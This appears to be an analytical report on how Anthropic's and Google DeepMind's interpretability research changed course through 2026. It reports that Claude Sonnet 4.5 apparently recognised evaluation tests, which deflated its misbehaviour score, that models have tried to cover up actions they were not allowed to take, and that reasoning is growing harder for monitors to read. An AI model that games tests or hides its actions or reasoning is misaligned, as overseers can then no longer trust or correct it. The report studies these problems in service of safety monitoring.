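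Google DeepMind rejects the premise that understanding must be nearly complete to have a significant impact. Amodei is closer to this view than to Olah's, because he expected every advance to make researchers better at diagnosing problems. If each advance brings some benefit, the failure of SAEs to beat linear probes at detecting harmful requests is evidence that the programme is in trouble, but it is much weaker evidence if the benefits come mostly at the end. In that case early successes are also less informative, so proponents can't treat Golden Gate Claude as evidence of progress while dismissing the unfavourable comparisons as premature.

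### Research taste and practical tasks

Researchers who expect the benefits of their work to come late have to decide what to work on in the meantime. Google DeepMind thinks they need regular feedback from practical problems to make sure they are getting closer to their goal. It calls these problems proxy tasks because each stands in for the goal.

Olah argues for nearly the opposite approach. He calls interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers don't yet agree on basic concepts and methods. In such a field, he expects people who follow their curiosity and sense of beauty to make more useful discoveries than people who work backwards from safety goals. He writes that researchers need a better map of the territory before they can move towards those goals.

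Anthropic's own strategy partly supports DeepMind's position. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic wrote that scientific progress usually depends on constantly checking ideas against "ground truth". Researchers have no ground truth for features, so mistakes in dictionary learning are hard to notice. Results on a practical task are easier to check, because a classifier either detects a harmful request or misses it.

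Practical tasks can also mislead researchers. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of DeepMind's framework, argues that the framework doesn't explain how anyone would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the goal. DeepMind's team mentions Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people optimise for it, and advises researchers to challenge their own proxies. The reviewer asks who should do this, when, and how.

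The reviewer's example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored zero for misbehaviour, but this seems to be partly because it recognised the tests. Nanda used the same audit to introduce his talk on DeepMind's change of direction. The example suits both sides because the researchers were working on a practical problem, and they found out how far they could trust a practical test by changing representations inside the model.

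The two positions are therefore closer in practice than in principle. Google DeepMind still wants exploratory research, provided there is at least one plausible way it could help, and Olah wants practical benefits eventually. They disagree mainly about how long curiosity should guide the work before someone checks whether it has produced anything useful.

### When other laboratories do less

In 2025 Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He added a commercial argument that Anthropic planned to sell its ability to explain AI decisions in industries such as mortgage lending, where the law can require an explanation, and that competitors who didn't like this could invest in interpretability too. That December, DeepMind's team instead announced its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

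This could be a reason for Anthropic to continue, because an extra group adds more when fewer others are working on the problem. Suppose each group has an independent 10 per cent chance of solving it. A group that joins nine others raises the overall chance of success by 3.9 percentage points (0.1 × 0.9⁹), while one that joins only two others raises it by 8.1 points (0.1 × 0.9²).

But the other groups may have left because they learned the problem was harder than they had thought. If each group's chance is really 4 per cent, a group that joins two others adds only 0.04 × 0.96², or 3.7 points, and the advantage of a less crowded field disappears. DeepMind's researchers did leave partly because of evidence, including results from other groups, and that evidence applies to Anthropic too. They also wanted to choose problems that suited their strengths, which is not evidence about whether the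 approach would work elsewhere.

The shortage that would make Anthropic's work more valuable is limited to one approach, because interest in interpretability as a whole didn't collapse. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an outsider's account. Researchers were optimistic after the first feature dictionaries, and tens of millions of dollars went into the field. By 2024 and 2025, they were confused again, because different teams got different features from the same model and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. They gave up on finding a single true technique, and the field became exciting again as they tried many others.

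### Lakatos's test

Philosophers of science have long debated when it is reasonable to give up on a struggling line of research. Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, argued that scientists don't abandon a theory as soon as a prediction fails. They keep a core of basic assumptions and revise the less central ones around it. He called the whole effort a research programme. A programme is progressive if its revisions predict new facts that observations then confirm, and degenerating if they only accommodate failed predictions.

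Two episodes in astronomy show the difference. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about one degree of where he had said it would be. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, which also differed slightly from the prediction. Nobody found that planet, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. The two proposals looked equally reasonable when Le Verrier made them.

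Lakatos set no time limit for giving up on a degenerating programme, because it can recover. Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic, objected that without a limit nobody can use the test to decide when to stop, because if it is reasonable to wait for a recovery, it is always reasonable to wait a little longer. Lakatos replied that people may stay with a struggling programme as long as they are honest about its record, and that funders may reasonably decline to support them.

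Neither philosopher wrote about neural networks, so applying their ideas here is this report's own interpretation, and someone who divided the research differently could reach another verdict. The core of Anthropic's programme would be the claim that language models store concepts in superposition and combine them in circuits that people can understand. Around that core, researchers revise the tools for finding features and circuits.

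Researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders to fix their inability to follow SAE features through the MLP layers. Transcoders then led to predictions about the original model that interventions confirmed, including predictions about swapping Texas for California and about how the model plans rhymes. Such predictions count as progress in Lakatos's sense, though each concerns only particular prompts.

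The same revision also hides failures. Error nodes add back whatever a transcoder can't predict, so a researcher can never refute a graph by comparing its output with the model's. Only interventions can refute it, and most published interventions used prompts where the method had worked.

The move to attention tracing in July 2025 filled a gap that the researchers had already acknowledged, which makes it look like a second repair, but it also soon led to findings they had not expected, such as attention heads that respond when a colour doesn't match an object. That November it also helped them explain why Claude gave wrong answers to users with harmful aims, and suppressing a single refusal feature restored most of the lost accuracy. These results are the best evidence that the programme was still progressive in late 2025.

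Attempts to list all of a model's features have been less successful. Researchers introduced revisions such as TopK and larger dictionaries mostly in response to known failures, and a complete list for a model like Claude still seems far away.

Cammarata now disputes the core itself, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the vision model that convinced much of the field. Lakatos thought people should judge a programme against its rivals, and Anthropic's dictionaries now compete with readable neurons, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens.

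On this reading, the programme has progressed as a way to explain particular behaviours, but has come closer to degenerating as a way to list everything in a model. Feyerabend's objection still stands, because neither verdict settles how many more years Anthropic should spend on it. Lakatos set no time limit, and astronomers could wait 56 years for an explanation of Mercury's orbit with little harm, but Anthropic faces a limit from outside the research. Amodei describes interpretability as being in a race with the growing intelligence of AI models, so even a method that works perfectly could arrive too late.

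### The statement of 3 December 2026

In his update on the team's priorities, Lindsey describes the attempt to fully understand neural networks as a "long-term research agenda" that was historically the team's main focus. The team now concentrates on work it expects to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also pursuing new research that describes how models think at different levels of abstraction.

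His first reasons concern the current needs of safety work. Anthropic wants interpretability to help explain misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

One worry is that developers may be losing an easier way to monitor models. Many current checks rely on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. These checks become less useful if the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly.

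A year earlier, Google DeepMind had warned about a more drastic version of this change. Its team thought it likely that developers would eventually build models that reason in vectors instead of words, because a vector can carry much more information than a token. Monitors could then no longer read the reasoning, and interpretability researchers would have to find a way to translate the vectors into language.

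This is close to Anthropic's original argument that behaviour alone can't expose a model that hides its aims. Anthropic used that argument in 2023 to support a long and uncertain research programme, and by the end of 2026 Lindsey was using a similar one to explain why the team needed usable monitors soon.

The other pressing need comes from real incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and models' attempts to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey writes that the team has recently put significant effort into investigating such cases. To do so, the team often needs to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision. Anthropic also has to explain the causes in terms the public can follow. DeepMind's team had turned to similar work in 2025.

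Lindsey's introduction describes the agenda that included dictionary learning and circuit tracing as the team's past focus, without naming either method. This implies that the agenda is now a lower priority, not that the team has abandoned either method. The team also hasn't given up basic research, since the update's summary lists the science of how models think and generalise alongside the safety applications. Studying models at several levels of abstraction also resembles what Olah hoped for in 2023, though he had wanted to establish a foundation of features and circuits first.

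The change was gradual. In an earlier note on the team's priorities, which Anthropic published in January 2024, Olah and four colleagues began by describing how the team had grown and could take on more work. By October 2026, Anthropic's regular update on the team's developing ideas had only one item, the improved Jacobian lens.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safety and security. The company had already reassigned dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The interpretability team had begun changing its priorities months earlier.
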